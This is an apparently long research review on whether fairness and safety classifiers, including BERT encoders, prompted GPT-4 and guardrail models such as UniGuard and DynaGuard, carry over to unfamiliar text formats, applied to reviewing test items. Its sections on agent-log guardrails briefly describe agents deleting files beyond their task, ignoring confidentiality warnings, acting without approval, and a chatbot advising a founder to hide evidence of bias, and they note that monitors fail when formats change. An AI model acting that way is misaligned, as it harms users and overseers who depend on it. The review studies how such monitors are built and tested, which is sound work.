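Two copies of the same encoder can perform very differently on unfamiliar texts, because in fine-tuning the classifier's weights start at random values and the training texts come in random order. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only these two things. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentence pairs like those in training. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. In one such pair, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

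The ETS encoders were trained on 439 texts, while McCoy and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of training examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that chance affects results more when there is less training data. Chance can also affect larger encoders more. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the error rate on a paraphrase task had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs of BERT-base and 2.24 between runs of BERT-large. BERT-large's complete failure on the new ETS formats, after a respectable result on familiar ones, may have been due to one unlucky run.

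Chance also affects a model before fine-tuning. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT that differed in the random seed of their original training, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Yang and Park trained 278 small models on artificial data about the geography of cities. They fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, then tested it on combinations of cities from both. Accuracy on these new combinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, though models that failed on them often did as well on familiar combinations as models that succeeded. The seed of the original training mattered much more than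 the seed of fine-tuning, so repeating the fine-tuning may not fix a poor starting model. These were toy models, and the effect may be smaller in a published encoder.

Stowe and colleagues report one score for each encoder, with no range across runs. BERT-base caught three of the 15 problematic texts in the new formats and DeBERTa caught two, but another run could easily reverse that order. A test maker who wants a small model for conversations would have to train several copies and compare them on labelled conversations, because scores on familiar formats will not show which copy is best. But anyone with enough labelled conversations for that comparison could also train on some of them, and then conversations would no longer be a new format.

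## The view that written rules carry over better than examples

Supporters of written rules hope that a test maker can write the rules once and reuse them for every new format, avoiding most of the labelling that a small encoder needs for each one. For example, the rule that a test text should contain nothing specific to one region does not mention speakers, turns or fields, so a language model that interprets it correctly should flag the mention of Thanksgiving in all three versions of the library announcement.

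*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a general version of this argument. Traditionally, developers label thousands of texts according to a policy and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the flagged texts have in common. If those texts also share a format, the classifier may treat the format as part of the policy. A classifier that reads the written policy along with each text should be less likely to make this mistake, because it doesn't have to infer the rules.

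The ETS experiment offers a rough test of this idea, because the researchers gave GPT-4 rules both with and without examples.

### The five ETS prompts

Stowe and colleagues used three prompts in the final tests. They also wrote longer versions of the generic and guideline prompts, but dropped them after trying them on the validation set.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Where the rules came from | One line from it |
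|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, short | 53 | General knowledge of bias in language models | "It should not contain biased, toxic, or unethical content." |
| Generic, long | 191 | The same, in more detail | "Do the test items avoid potentially triggering or offensive content?" |
| Guideline, short | 197 | The ETS guidelines, in eight points | "It should not mention religion." |
| Guideline, long | 1,081 | A summary of the entire guidelines, written with GPT-4's help | "Tests shouldn't require unrelated knowledge about religion." |
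| Data-driven | 142 | Problems in the researchers' own texts | "No mention of anything difficult or challenging." |

The data-driven prompt also consists of rules, but the researchers derived them from examples. It has rules against romance, fake news and overcrowding but none about religion, presumably because religion had caused no problems in the texts they looked at.

The long guideline prompt covered the guidelines most fully, but on the validation set it caught one of 24 problematic texts, while the short version caught six. This may be weak evidence against written rules, because much of the long prompt describes the guidelines instead of stating them, and that may matter more than its length. The prompt reviews competing definitions of fairness, mentions that the guidelines cover artificial intelligence, and refers to a list of topics likely to upset test takers but names only three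 of them. A human reviewer would also have trouble applying it.

### How GPT-4 rewrote its own instructions

Self-correction changes the wording of a prompt and leaves the model itself alone. It works as follows:

1. The researchers draw a small batch of labelled training texts and insert the first one into the prompt.
2. GPT-4 answers true or false. If the answer matches the label, the next text follows.
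3. If GPT-4 missed an issue, it receives an instruction to think about what might be unfair in the text, and to add or modify restrictions to cover it.
4. If GPT-4 raised a false alarm, the instruction is to remove or revise restrictions so that the text can pass.
5. The process continues with the revised prompt until GPT-4 gets every text in the batch right, its answers stop changing, or it reaches a set number of passes.
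6. The researchers draw another batch and repeat the process. They keep the best-scoring prompt from the final batch.

GPT-4 tended to add a sentence with a new restriction after a miss and to hedge an existing sentence after a false alarm.

Stowe and colleagues show how the short generic prompt changed between batches. At first, it required that a text not "reflect any special skills, abilities, or culture". After one batch, it also ruled out questions about personal financial decisions but allowed questions about opinions and experiences that did not favor a particular group. After the final batch, it included a warning against assuming "a certain life stage or financial status, such as retirement planning".

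The new rules probably came from particular training texts, one of which may have been about retirement. GPT-4 generalized somewhat, from retirement to other stages of life. But the word "culture", which most clearly covered Thanksgiving and Taylor Swift, disappeared in the first revision and never came back. So although a self-corrected prompt reads like a set of general rules, its content depends partly on which texts happened to be in the batches.

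In long runs of self-correction, GPT-4 sometimes returned a prompt that didn't meet the specifications, and Stowe and colleagues had to abandon the run. Even when it followed instructions, many rounds of revision left the prompt unwieldy and self-contradictory, and performance fell rapidly. This is a risk because each revision responds to a single text and can undo an earlier one. They recommend using six to 20 texts in total. They could not get self-correction to work on the long guideline prompt, because GPT-4 either commented on a single testing procedure or rewrote the whole prompt to fit one text.

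### Rules with and without examples

In the ETS results, recall rose from 0.29 on familiar formats to 0.47 on new ones for the self-corrected guideline prompt, but fell from 0.71 to 0.13 for the data-driven prompt with self-correction and examples. These two results seem to support written rules strongly, but the prompts differ both in where their rules came from and in whether they included examples, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

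The full set of results is more informative. Three prompts, each with and without self-correction, make six sets of rules, and the researchers tested each set with and without examples. These are the average recall figures, counting the paper's misprinted 0.67 as 0.07:

| | Recall, in-domain | Recall, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of rules, no examples | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Six sets of rules, with examples | 0.58 | 0.13 |

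Examples nearly doubled recall on familiar formats but more than halved it on new ones. There, they lowered recall for every set of rules except the uncorrected generic prompt, whose recall was zero without them. All six comparisons use the same 15 problematic texts, so they are not independent, but they are still the best evidence in the ETS data that written rules carry over better than examples. Stowe and colleagues do not discuss this evidence, and in the body of their paper they rate examples above self-correction on both test sets.

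The precision and recall figures show that GPT-4, when given examples, flagged 14 to 20 of the 48 familiar texts, depending on the prompt, but only one to five of the 66 texts in new formats. Without examples, it flagged eight to 15 of those 66, excluding results from the uncorrected generic prompt.

One possible explanation is that the examples conveyed more than the researchers intended. All six came from the familiar item types. If the unfair ones were all announcements by a single speaker dwelling on something upsetting, GPT-4 may have flagged texts that resembled them. A passing mention of Thanksgiving in a dialogue would not resemble any of them. This is a guess, since Stowe and colleagues did not try examples in other formats.

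The examples may instead have made GPT-4 better at detecting emotion issues and worse at detecting KSA issues, whatever the format. With the data-driven prompt alone, it caught 50% of emotion issues and 47% of KSA issues across both test sets. With examples added, it caught 56% and 36%, and with self-correction as well, 59% and 24%. Most of the problematic conversations and written requests have KSA issues, so a shift towards emotion issues would lower recall on those formats even if format made no difference. But many of the KSA issues in these figures come from the new formats, so trouble with format could equally have produced the apparent shift, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

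One result seems to favor examples. The data-driven prompt with examples had the highest F1 on the new formats (0.50, against 0.47 without them). With examples, GPT-4 flagged five texts, all correctly. Without them, it flagged 15, seven of them correctly. The examples prevented eight false alarms, but GPT-4 also missed two more real issues with them. The prompt without examples is better when recall matters most.

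The self-corrected guideline prompt also caught seven of the 15, so the specific rules about golf and Fahrenheit carried over about as well as rules based on the official guidelines.

### Classifiers trained to read a policy

GPT-4 had no special training in applying a developer's rules, but since 2025 several groups have trained models to do this. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000, including "Do not discuss religion" and "Do not give discounts". They combined these into 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a user and a chatbot. GPT-4o then labelled the conversation by checking one rule at a time, because general-purpose models are most accurate that way.

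The researchers fine-tuned their models on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from existing safety datasets. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and a verdict and receives a reward for good answers. They tested the models on 543 examples whose rules did not appear in training. The largest version of DynaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model trained on a fixed list of harms.

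A further experiment shows that the varied rules accounted for much of the improvement. Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model on safety data alone, and it scored 33.3 on the unfamiliar rules. When they trained it on their policies and conversations instead, it scored 75.4. That training also raised its score on a separate safety benchmark from 41.0 to 68.0, although the policies did not include standard safety categories. The results are good for unfamiliar rules but provide little evidence about unfamiliar formats, because the training and test examples were both chats between a user and a chatbot.

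PolicyGuard-4B, a model for checking AI agents that use websites, was tested more directly on format. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) started with 733 logs of an agent's actions and wrote 2,195 rules with GPT-4o's help, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". They paired logs with rules to make about 60,000 examples, and report that the model stayed accurate on website domains it had not seen in training. But every input followed one template, which contained the rule, the actions and some details about the website.

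Pham and colleagues later tested PolicyGuard-4B on other material. Its F1 was 88 on its own benchmark, 72 on DynaGuard's conversations and only 7 on a different set of agent logs. For those logs, the task changed along with the format, from finding broken rules to finding unsafe behavior. Still, a model trained to read rules can evidently work well on only a quite narrow range of texts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are meant to apply any policy a developer writes. OpenAI trained an earlier internal model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about whether content violated a policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every judgement was right. The larger model judged 46.3% of texts correctly,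 compared with 32.5% for the model it was based on and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Few test makers have that many labels (the ETS training set had 439 texts), so this limitation matters less to them than to a large social media company.

Test makers can also run these models in-house. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card, the larger version fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists a much smaller alternative, Mistral AI's Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters and also reads a policy from its prompt.

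### Whether the models really use the rules

A model given a policy can still judge content by its own standard of harm. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that guardrail models often learn to match surface patterns to fixed labels, so adding a new policy to the prompt may not change the judgement. Its remedy is to train the model on the same content under different rules, recomputing the correct label each time. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a related check on training data, in which a second model verifies that each written explanation considers only one policy, without other criteria or the model's default rules.

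*LPG* (2026) tests for the problem by taking texts that broke a rule, deleting every rule each text broke, and changing the correct answer to "safe". A model that still flags the text is not relying on the rules it was given. A test maker could do the same by removing the rule about regional content and checking whether a text about Thanksgiving now passes.

This matters more for test fairness than for most kinds of moderation. A model's default definition of harmful content may well include insults and violence, but it is unlikely to include words like "hoagie" that some test takers may not know. If the model falls back on that definition when a text has an unfamiliar format, it will mainly miss KSA issues.

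### Newer models and longer rules

No published study appears to have given recent models a test maker's fairness guidelines, so the nearest evidence comes from content moderation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of earlier moderation decisions. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. With the examples, the frontier models took about three times as long to run and cost about three times as much.

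Majumdar and colleagues used only social media posts, so they could not test whether examples become harmful when the format changes, as seems to have happened at ETS. Their results do suggest that recent models can use long instructions. The full policy was about 3,000 words long, and adding its detailed enforcement rules roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. GPT-4's failure with the long ETS prompt may therefore have had more to do with GPT-4 and that particular summary than with long guidelines in general.

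The models may not have used the whole policy, though. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for supporting excerpts, Gemma 4, one of the best open models, never cited half of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post. A version of Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it was built from (0.14 against 0.44), and giving it the full policy did not close the gap. A test maker who wants a model to follow unusual rules should probably avoid one trained on a fixed list of harms.

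*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on harder policies and conversations of several turns, asking them to name exactly which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the full set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the prompt. This scoring is stricter than a test maker needs, since a test maker mainly needs to know whether a text breaks any rule. But the drop caused by exceptions is relevant to ETS, whose guidelines allow many sensitive topics if the test requires them.

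Asking about fewer rules at a time may help. Hoover and colleagues found that a general-purpose model without their training became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. A test maker could ask the model about each of the eight points in the short guideline prompt separately and flag a text if any answer is yes. This would take eight queries per text, and each query would have to include the exceptions to its rule. Otherwise the model would, for example, flag the symptoms of an illness in a test for doctors.

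## The view that a classifier must be trained on the same case in many formats

DynaGuard and PolicyGuard-4B can apply rules they have never seen, but each learned from texts in only one format. Pham and colleagues think this is why such guardrails fail on other formats. Their remedy is to train on each case in several formats, so that the format is no longer a useful clue to the label.

UniGuard, the method Pham and colleagues built on this idea, detects unsafe content such as privacy leaks, malicious code and reckless actions by AI agents. It does not detect fairness issues, and they did not try it on test questions, but their work is still the most direct test of the idea.

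### One case in five formats

Pham and colleagues selected 1,000 cases from four public collections of prompts and chatbot replies. A language model then wrote further versions of each case. (They chose a model with its refusals removed, because an ordinary one might decline to write harmful examples.)

| Format | Texts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 1,000 | 53 |
| Assistant's response | 496 | 130 |
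| Conversation | 1,000 | 275 |
| Log of one AI agent using tools | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Log of several agents working together | 1,994 | 1,042 |

There are 8,482 texts in total, and 71% of them are one of the two kinds of agent log. (Another table in the paper counts 2,000 conversations.) In each of the three generated formats, about half the texts are safe and half are unsafe, so a classifier can't do well by guessing from the format.

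"The same case" is a loose description. The four texts in the paper's own sample all involve presentations, but the original is safe, while the other three are unsafe and each involves a different harm. The original is a harmless answer to someone who wants to give a good presentation at work. In the agent log, an agent that should delete old presentation files deletes all presentation files. In the multi-agent log, a reviewing agent ignores a confidentiality warning about material for a presentation. In the conversation, a chatbot advises a founder to hide evidence of bias from investors.

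This follows from the language model's instructions, which are to write a new case without copying the source. The library announcement is a stricter example of one case in several formats, because every version has the same problem. UniGuard's results are therefore better evidence about training on many formats than about rewriting the same content.

### The three training losses

UniGuard-0.6B starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guardrail model with 600 million parameters, about five times as many as BERT-base. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of three losses, each measuring a different kind of error.

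**The classification loss** is the usual one. For a text *i* with the correct label *y*, it is

L_class = −log p_i(y),

where p_i(y) is the probability the model gives to that label. A probability of 0.95 costs 0.05, and a probability of 0.60 costs 0.51. This loss treats every text separately, so it does not use the fact that two texts belong to the same case.

**The contrastive loss** does use it. The model turns each text into a list of 256 numbers, *z*, scaled to length 1. The product z_i · z_j is then close to 1 if the model represents texts *i* and *j* in much the same way. Each training batch has 32 texts, two from each of 16 groups that share a case and a label. If *k* is the partner of text *i*, the loss is

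L_contrast = −log [ exp(z_i · z_k / 0.07) ÷ Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / 0.07) ],

where the sum runs over the texts that the model compares with *i*, including *k*. Suppose there is only one other text. If *i* has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.6 to the other text, the loss is 0.06. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 2.9. Training therefore pulls partners together and pushes everything else away, including versions of the same case that have the opposite label.

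**The calibration loss** concerns the model's confidence. Let *c* be the probability the model gives to whichever label it chooses for a text, and let *r* be the average probability it gives to the correct label on the text's partners. The loss is

L_calib = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

The 0.2 term penalizes overconfidence, and the 0.1 term penalizes underconfidence. Neither applies to gaps of up to 0.05. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because a confident mistake gets through without review, while an unconfident correct answer only leads to an unnecessary review.

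Suppose a fairness classifier trained this way gives the library talk a 0.95 probability of having an issue and the email version a 0.60 probability. Both answers are right. For the talk, *c* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.60, so the loss is 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.05)² = 0.018. For the email, the values are reversed, and the loss is 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.009. Training lowers the model's confidence about the talk because its confidence is much lower for the same content in another format.

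When the model is wrong, the formula can increase its confidence in the wrong answer. If the email's probability of an issue were 0.40, for example, the model would call it fair with a confidence of 0.60. The calibration loss would again be 0.009, and it would push that confidence up. This should matter little in practice, since the classification loss pushes the other way about 40 times as strongly.

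The total loss is L_class + 0.3 × L_contrast + L_calib.

### Results on three benchmarks

Pham and colleagues tested the model on three collections from other research groups. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 logs of AI agents, with an average of nine turns each. PolicyGuardBench pairs logs of web agents with rules, and DynaBench pairs chats with policies.

The comparison includes guardrails built for each kind of material. Among them is AgentDoG, a model for judging agent logs that *AgentDoG* (2026) introduced. These are the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

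| Model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Prompts and responses | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Agent logs with rules | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Chats with policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
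| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Many formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Four of the guardrails score below 10 on at least one benchmark. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, the model UniGuard started from, scores between 66 and 86 on eight sets of prompts and responses, so it works reasonably well on that kind of text. UniGuard's scores on those sets are only 0.35 points lower on average, and it does not collapse on any of the three benchmarks.

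The very low scores come from classifiers that flag hardly anything. On ATBench, Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 3.8% of the unsafe logs, though 86% of its flags were correct. A plausible reason, given in *AgentDoG*, is that chat guardrails mainly judge the last message, while an agent can do harm halfway through and still end with a harmless reply.

UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is the same as that of a program that flags every log. Of the 1,000 logs, 497 are unsafe, so such a program would have a precision of 0.497 and a recall of 1. Pham and colleagues don't report UniGuard's precision or recall, so we can't tell from F1 alone whether it distinguishes safe logs from unsafe ones or flags most of them. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, Llama 3.1 8B has an F1 of 61.9 but classifies only 45% of the logs correctly, which is worse than chance.

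The near tie with GPT-5.2 on ATBench also depends on which paper's score for GPT-5.2 is used. Li and colleagues reported an F1 of 71.8 for that model, five points higher than Pham and colleagues did.

### Where the gain comes from

Pham and colleagues also trained the model without one or both of the added losses:

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
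| None (the starting model) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Multi-format data, classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| With calibration loss added | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| With contrastive loss added | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| With both added | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Average F1 rises by 45 points. Ordinary training on the new data accounts for 32 of them, and the contrastive loss adds about 13. The calibration loss doesn't improve F1, and lowers it when used without the contrastive loss.

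A test maker could therefore get most of the benefit with ordinary training methods. The exact form of the contrastive loss also seems to matter little. Pham and colleagues tried a simpler alternative that only rewards similar predictions for different versions of the same case, and it averaged 68.4. Larger starting models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, averaged 69.2.

It is harder to say what in the data helped. The starting model had trained on prompts and responses, and the new data gave it almost 6,000 agent logs as well as a variety of formats. It also got a new output layer, and probably flagged far more texts than before, which by itself raises F1 on a benchmark like ATBench. The obvious control is a model trained on 8,482 texts in a single format, and the paper doesn't have one. AgentDoG comes closest. It specializes in agent logs, but it averages 65.9 across the three benchmarks,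 less than three points behind UniGuard. (It is a larger model and had far more training data.)

Pham and colleagues removed one format at a time. Leaving out prompts, responses or conversations lowered the average by about 0.2 points. Leaving out the single-agent logs lowered it by 3.2 points, and leaving out the multi-agent logs lowered it by 2.0. These small losses could mean that the other formats make up for a missing one, as the view predicts. But the two kinds of log resemble each other, and no run left out both.

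### Confidence and deferral

The calibration loss is more useful for deciding which texts a person should check. Pham and colleagues measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 43 points for the starting model, 30 for UniGuard without the calibration loss and 8 with it. Thermometer, an existing method that corrects a model's confidence after training, reduced the error to 10, so most of this benefit does not require a special loss either.

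They then used the model's decision only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, and sent the remaining cases to a reviewer. They chose the threshold using cases from their own data, requiring that the model still decide at least 80% of them.

| Benchmark | Calibration loss | Share the model decided | F1 on those | F1 on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Yes | 73% | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| ATBench | No | 34% | 87.5 | 66.0 |
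| PolicyGuardBench | Yes | 78% | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| PolicyGuardBench | No | 42% | 79.9 | 66.8 |
| DynaBench | Yes | 76% | 82.3 | 74.9 |
| DynaBench | No | 41% | 85.4 | 74.8 |

With the calibration loss, the reviewers' workload on new material was close to what the threshold was set to produce. Without it, reviewers would have received around 60% of the texts instead of 20%. The F1 scores of the two versions aren't comparable, because the version without the loss classified only the easiest texts. For a fair comparison, both versions would have to classify the same share of texts.

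The rise in F1 on ATBench from 66.4 to 75.0 also suggests that UniGuard has some ability to tell unsafe logs from safe ones, because F1 would stay about the same if the model's confidence were unrelated to the right answer. On PolicyGuardBench, however, sending 22% of the cases to a reviewer raised F1 on the rest by only 2.4 points. Most of the mistakes must have been in high-confidence cases, which no reviewer would see.

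### How new the formats were

None of the three benchmarks uses an entirely new format. UniGuard had trained on agent logs, so ATBench tests whether it can read them in a new layout. This is like training a classifier on emails from one template and testing it on emails from another. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench add a written policy to logs and chats. Pham and colleagues call a format that is entirely missing from training "family-unseen", but none of their benchmarks is in that category.

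UniGuard's training data also included examples of every type of failure in ATBench, though in other logs. Pham and colleagues had the language model write agent logs around 14 types of failure, such as acting without approval or trusting a tool's results too readily. These match the types in *AgentDoG* one for one, and ATBench uses the same scheme.

The training data in the main experiment included conversations, the format that caused problems for the ETS classifiers. Leaving them out barely changed the score on DynaBench, which was 74.8 without them and 74.9 with them. This is only weak evidence that a classifier can work on conversations without being trained on them, because the starting model was a chat guardrail that already scored 56.7 on DynaBench.

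Finally, a language model wrote most of the training texts. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that logs written this way may be simpler than real ones. They also don't claim that UniGuard can handle new subjects or new kinds of harm.

### Whether variety is enough

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, ran the kind of test that UniGuard lacks. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal numbers of a large language model without changing the model. When they trained it on portions of six collections of agent logs, it averaged 86.2 macro F1 on the rest. When they instead trained it on five collections and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each in turn, the average fell to 65.7.

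The score dropped unevenly, from 97.0 to 89.4 on one collection but from 94.5 to 58.7 on ATBench. Part of the drop comes from a change in labelling standard, since each collection has its own definition of unsafe. Training on five collections gave a better result than AgentDoG's 61.1, so variety helped somewhat. Examples from the collection being tested helped much more, but a test maker with a new item type won't have any such examples.

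Google DeepMind had a similar experience with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on both short requests and conversations. One of their best probes still missed 26% of the harmful conversations in the test data, compared with 9% of the harmful short requests.

### Whether variety is necessary

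In the same experiments, a better probe design largely made up for a format missing from the training data. A probe trained without very long inputs missed 88% of the harmful requests buried in them. Adding long inputs to the training data cut this to 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also tried a probe that scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, rather than averaging over the whole text, so that harmless text around a harmful request can't dilute the score. This probe missed 3% without any long inputs in training. They conclude that good performance across many kinds of input requires both varied data and a suitable design.

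The design change could also help with test fairness, since many fairness issues are a word or two in an otherwise harmless text.

Another alternative is to convert the new format back into the old one. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 11 guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. These guardrails usually receive each action as a structured record with field names and brackets, rather like the generated emails at ETS. For the test, a program rewrote each action as a typed computer command and checked that it could recover the original exactly. Everything else stayed the same, including the label, so the test isolates the effect of format much better than the ETS experiment or UniGuard.

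The share of harmless actions blocked rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the five specialized guardrail models, including TS-Guard, where it rose from 8% to 29%. The error rates of the strongest general-purpose models changed by no more than 3.4 points. A 40-line program that turned the commands back into records eliminated the problem. A test maker could do the same with a templated email by removing the field names, but no simple program can turn a conversation into a talk. *Defensive M2S* (2026) instead describes guardrails that learn from compressed versions of conversations.

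The fifth specialized model, StepGuard, also performed steadily when the format changed, although it was trained only on records. This shows that a classifier can handle a new format without having been trained on several. StepGuard's training data paired different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to focus on the action, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five models are too few to tell what made the difference.

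How much variety a classifier needs may also depend on what it has to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three tasks, using several kinds of text for each. For detecting high-stakes situations, these included chats, medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and tool logs. On this task, a probe trained without the kind of text it was tested on still got 95% of the improvement that came from training on all kinds. The figure was 90% for detecting harmful replies and about two-thirds for judging whether a reply followed the user's instructions.

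Emotion issues share a vocabulary, so they could well behave like high-stakes situations, while KSA issues may be closer to the harder case. This is a guess that a test maker could check with the method below.

### What the method would require for test items

Checkervarty gives a rule of thumb for the amount of data. Train a classifier on one kind of text and measure how well it ranks texts of the other kinds, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. If *T* is the average result and *K* is the number of kinds, a mixed training set has to be about

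R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as large as a set for one kind alone to bring the same share of the possible improvement on that kind. With six item types, as at ETS, *R* is 1.2 if *T* is 0.98 and 3 if *T* is 0.80. The rule is only accurate to within a factor of two or three. It comes from probes on large language models, which needed just 7 to 17 texts of one kind to get half of the improvement. A small encoder would probably need many more.

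A language model could do the rewriting in very little time. Writing each of the 55 or so problematic ETS training texts in the five other item types would produce about 275 new texts. If only those were rewritten, the classifier might learn that emails are usually unfair, so the clean texts need rewriting too. Rewriting all 439 training texts would add 2,195 texts.

Checking them would take longer, because someone has to confirm every label. A rewrite can remove an issue, as adding a date to the library's email might, or introduce one, such as a job title that some test takers won't know. Wrong labels would do more harm with the contrastive loss, which would pull mismatched texts together. If checking all the rewrites is too much work, it may be reasonable to concentrate on clean texts and a small number of problematic ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*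 (2026) reports encouraging results with few positive examples and many negative ones, though for spam, which is easier to recognize than a KSA issue. Some of the extra spam messages that a language model wrote for that study were nearly identical, so a large set of generated texts can be less varied than its size suggests.

A test maker who already knows the next item type can include it in the rewriting, so the format won't be new to the classifier. For item types that nobody has planned yet, the question is whether training on five formats helps with a sixth. One could test this directly with the ETS texts by training one encoder on every text in all the formats except conversations, and another on the same number of texts in one format. Both would then classify the conversations. Pham and colleagues' results make it likely that the first encoder would do better, but they don't show how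 much better.

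## The view that people must review every new format

Test makers who hold this view may still use a classifier to discard hopeless drafts or to set the order in which people read drafts, but a person also reads the drafts it doesn't flag. Stowe and colleagues recommend this for their own classifiers. A false alarm does a test maker little harm, while a missed issue can lower people's scores on a university admissions test.

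A new format can also be unfair in itself. ETS lists unfamiliar item types among the common sources of KSA issues, because test takers may have to select cells in a matrix, build a graph or highlight sentences in a passage. People who have never done this on a screen may lose marks even when they know the answer. A classifier that receives only the words can't detect the problem. This is a reason for people to review each new format once, before anyone writes questions in it. Whether they must also read every text in that format depends on how much a classifier misses.

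### How human fairness review works

ETS (2016) describes its procedures in a manual for test makers in other countries. Trained reviewers check every question and every stimulus before it appears in a test. Writers can't review their own questions, and people who submit questions can't choose who reviews them. As far as possible, the reviewer has no stake in the test. If a reviewer challenges a question, nobody may use it until the dispute is settled and the outcome is recorded.

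The reviewers have much more information than a classifier that receives only text. They see everything a test taker would see, including pictures, and they know what the test is supposed to measure and who will take it.

In ETS's experience, reviewers need to practice using the guidelines as well as read them. Trainees apply them to sample questions and discuss the results, and the samples they disagree about are the most useful. ETS also advises test makers to record disputes between writers and reviewers. If the same dispute keeps coming up, the guidelines are probably ambiguous or incomplete.

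The Duolingo English Test, an online test used mainly for university admissions, uses both software and people to review its content. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 writes reading passages and questions for the test. Automatic filters remove some of the output, such as questions that are extremely long or don't fit the passage. People then review the rest for fairness and quality. The fairness reviewers also check facts, because language models sometimes produce false statements. Each type of task has its own quality review. The test developers use the reviewers' findings to improve GPT-4's prompts, the filters and the review guidelines, so human review of a new format also improves how the software handles it.

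### Which rejected questions a model missed

*Automated item evaluation* tests how well a model can predict decisions like these. The researchers used 52,759 English and mathematics questions for American students in grades 3 to 11. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of them, for reasons ranging from factual errors to corrupted data.

In their model, one DeBERTa encoder processes the question. A small language model, instructed to look for cultural bias among other faults, writes a two-sentence critique of the question, and a second DeBERTa encoder processes the critique. The final layers combine both encoders' outputs into a probability of rejection.

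At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model correctly flagged 64% of the rejected questions and passed 81% of the acceptable ones. It did much better in mathematics (an F1 of 0.73) than in English (0.51).

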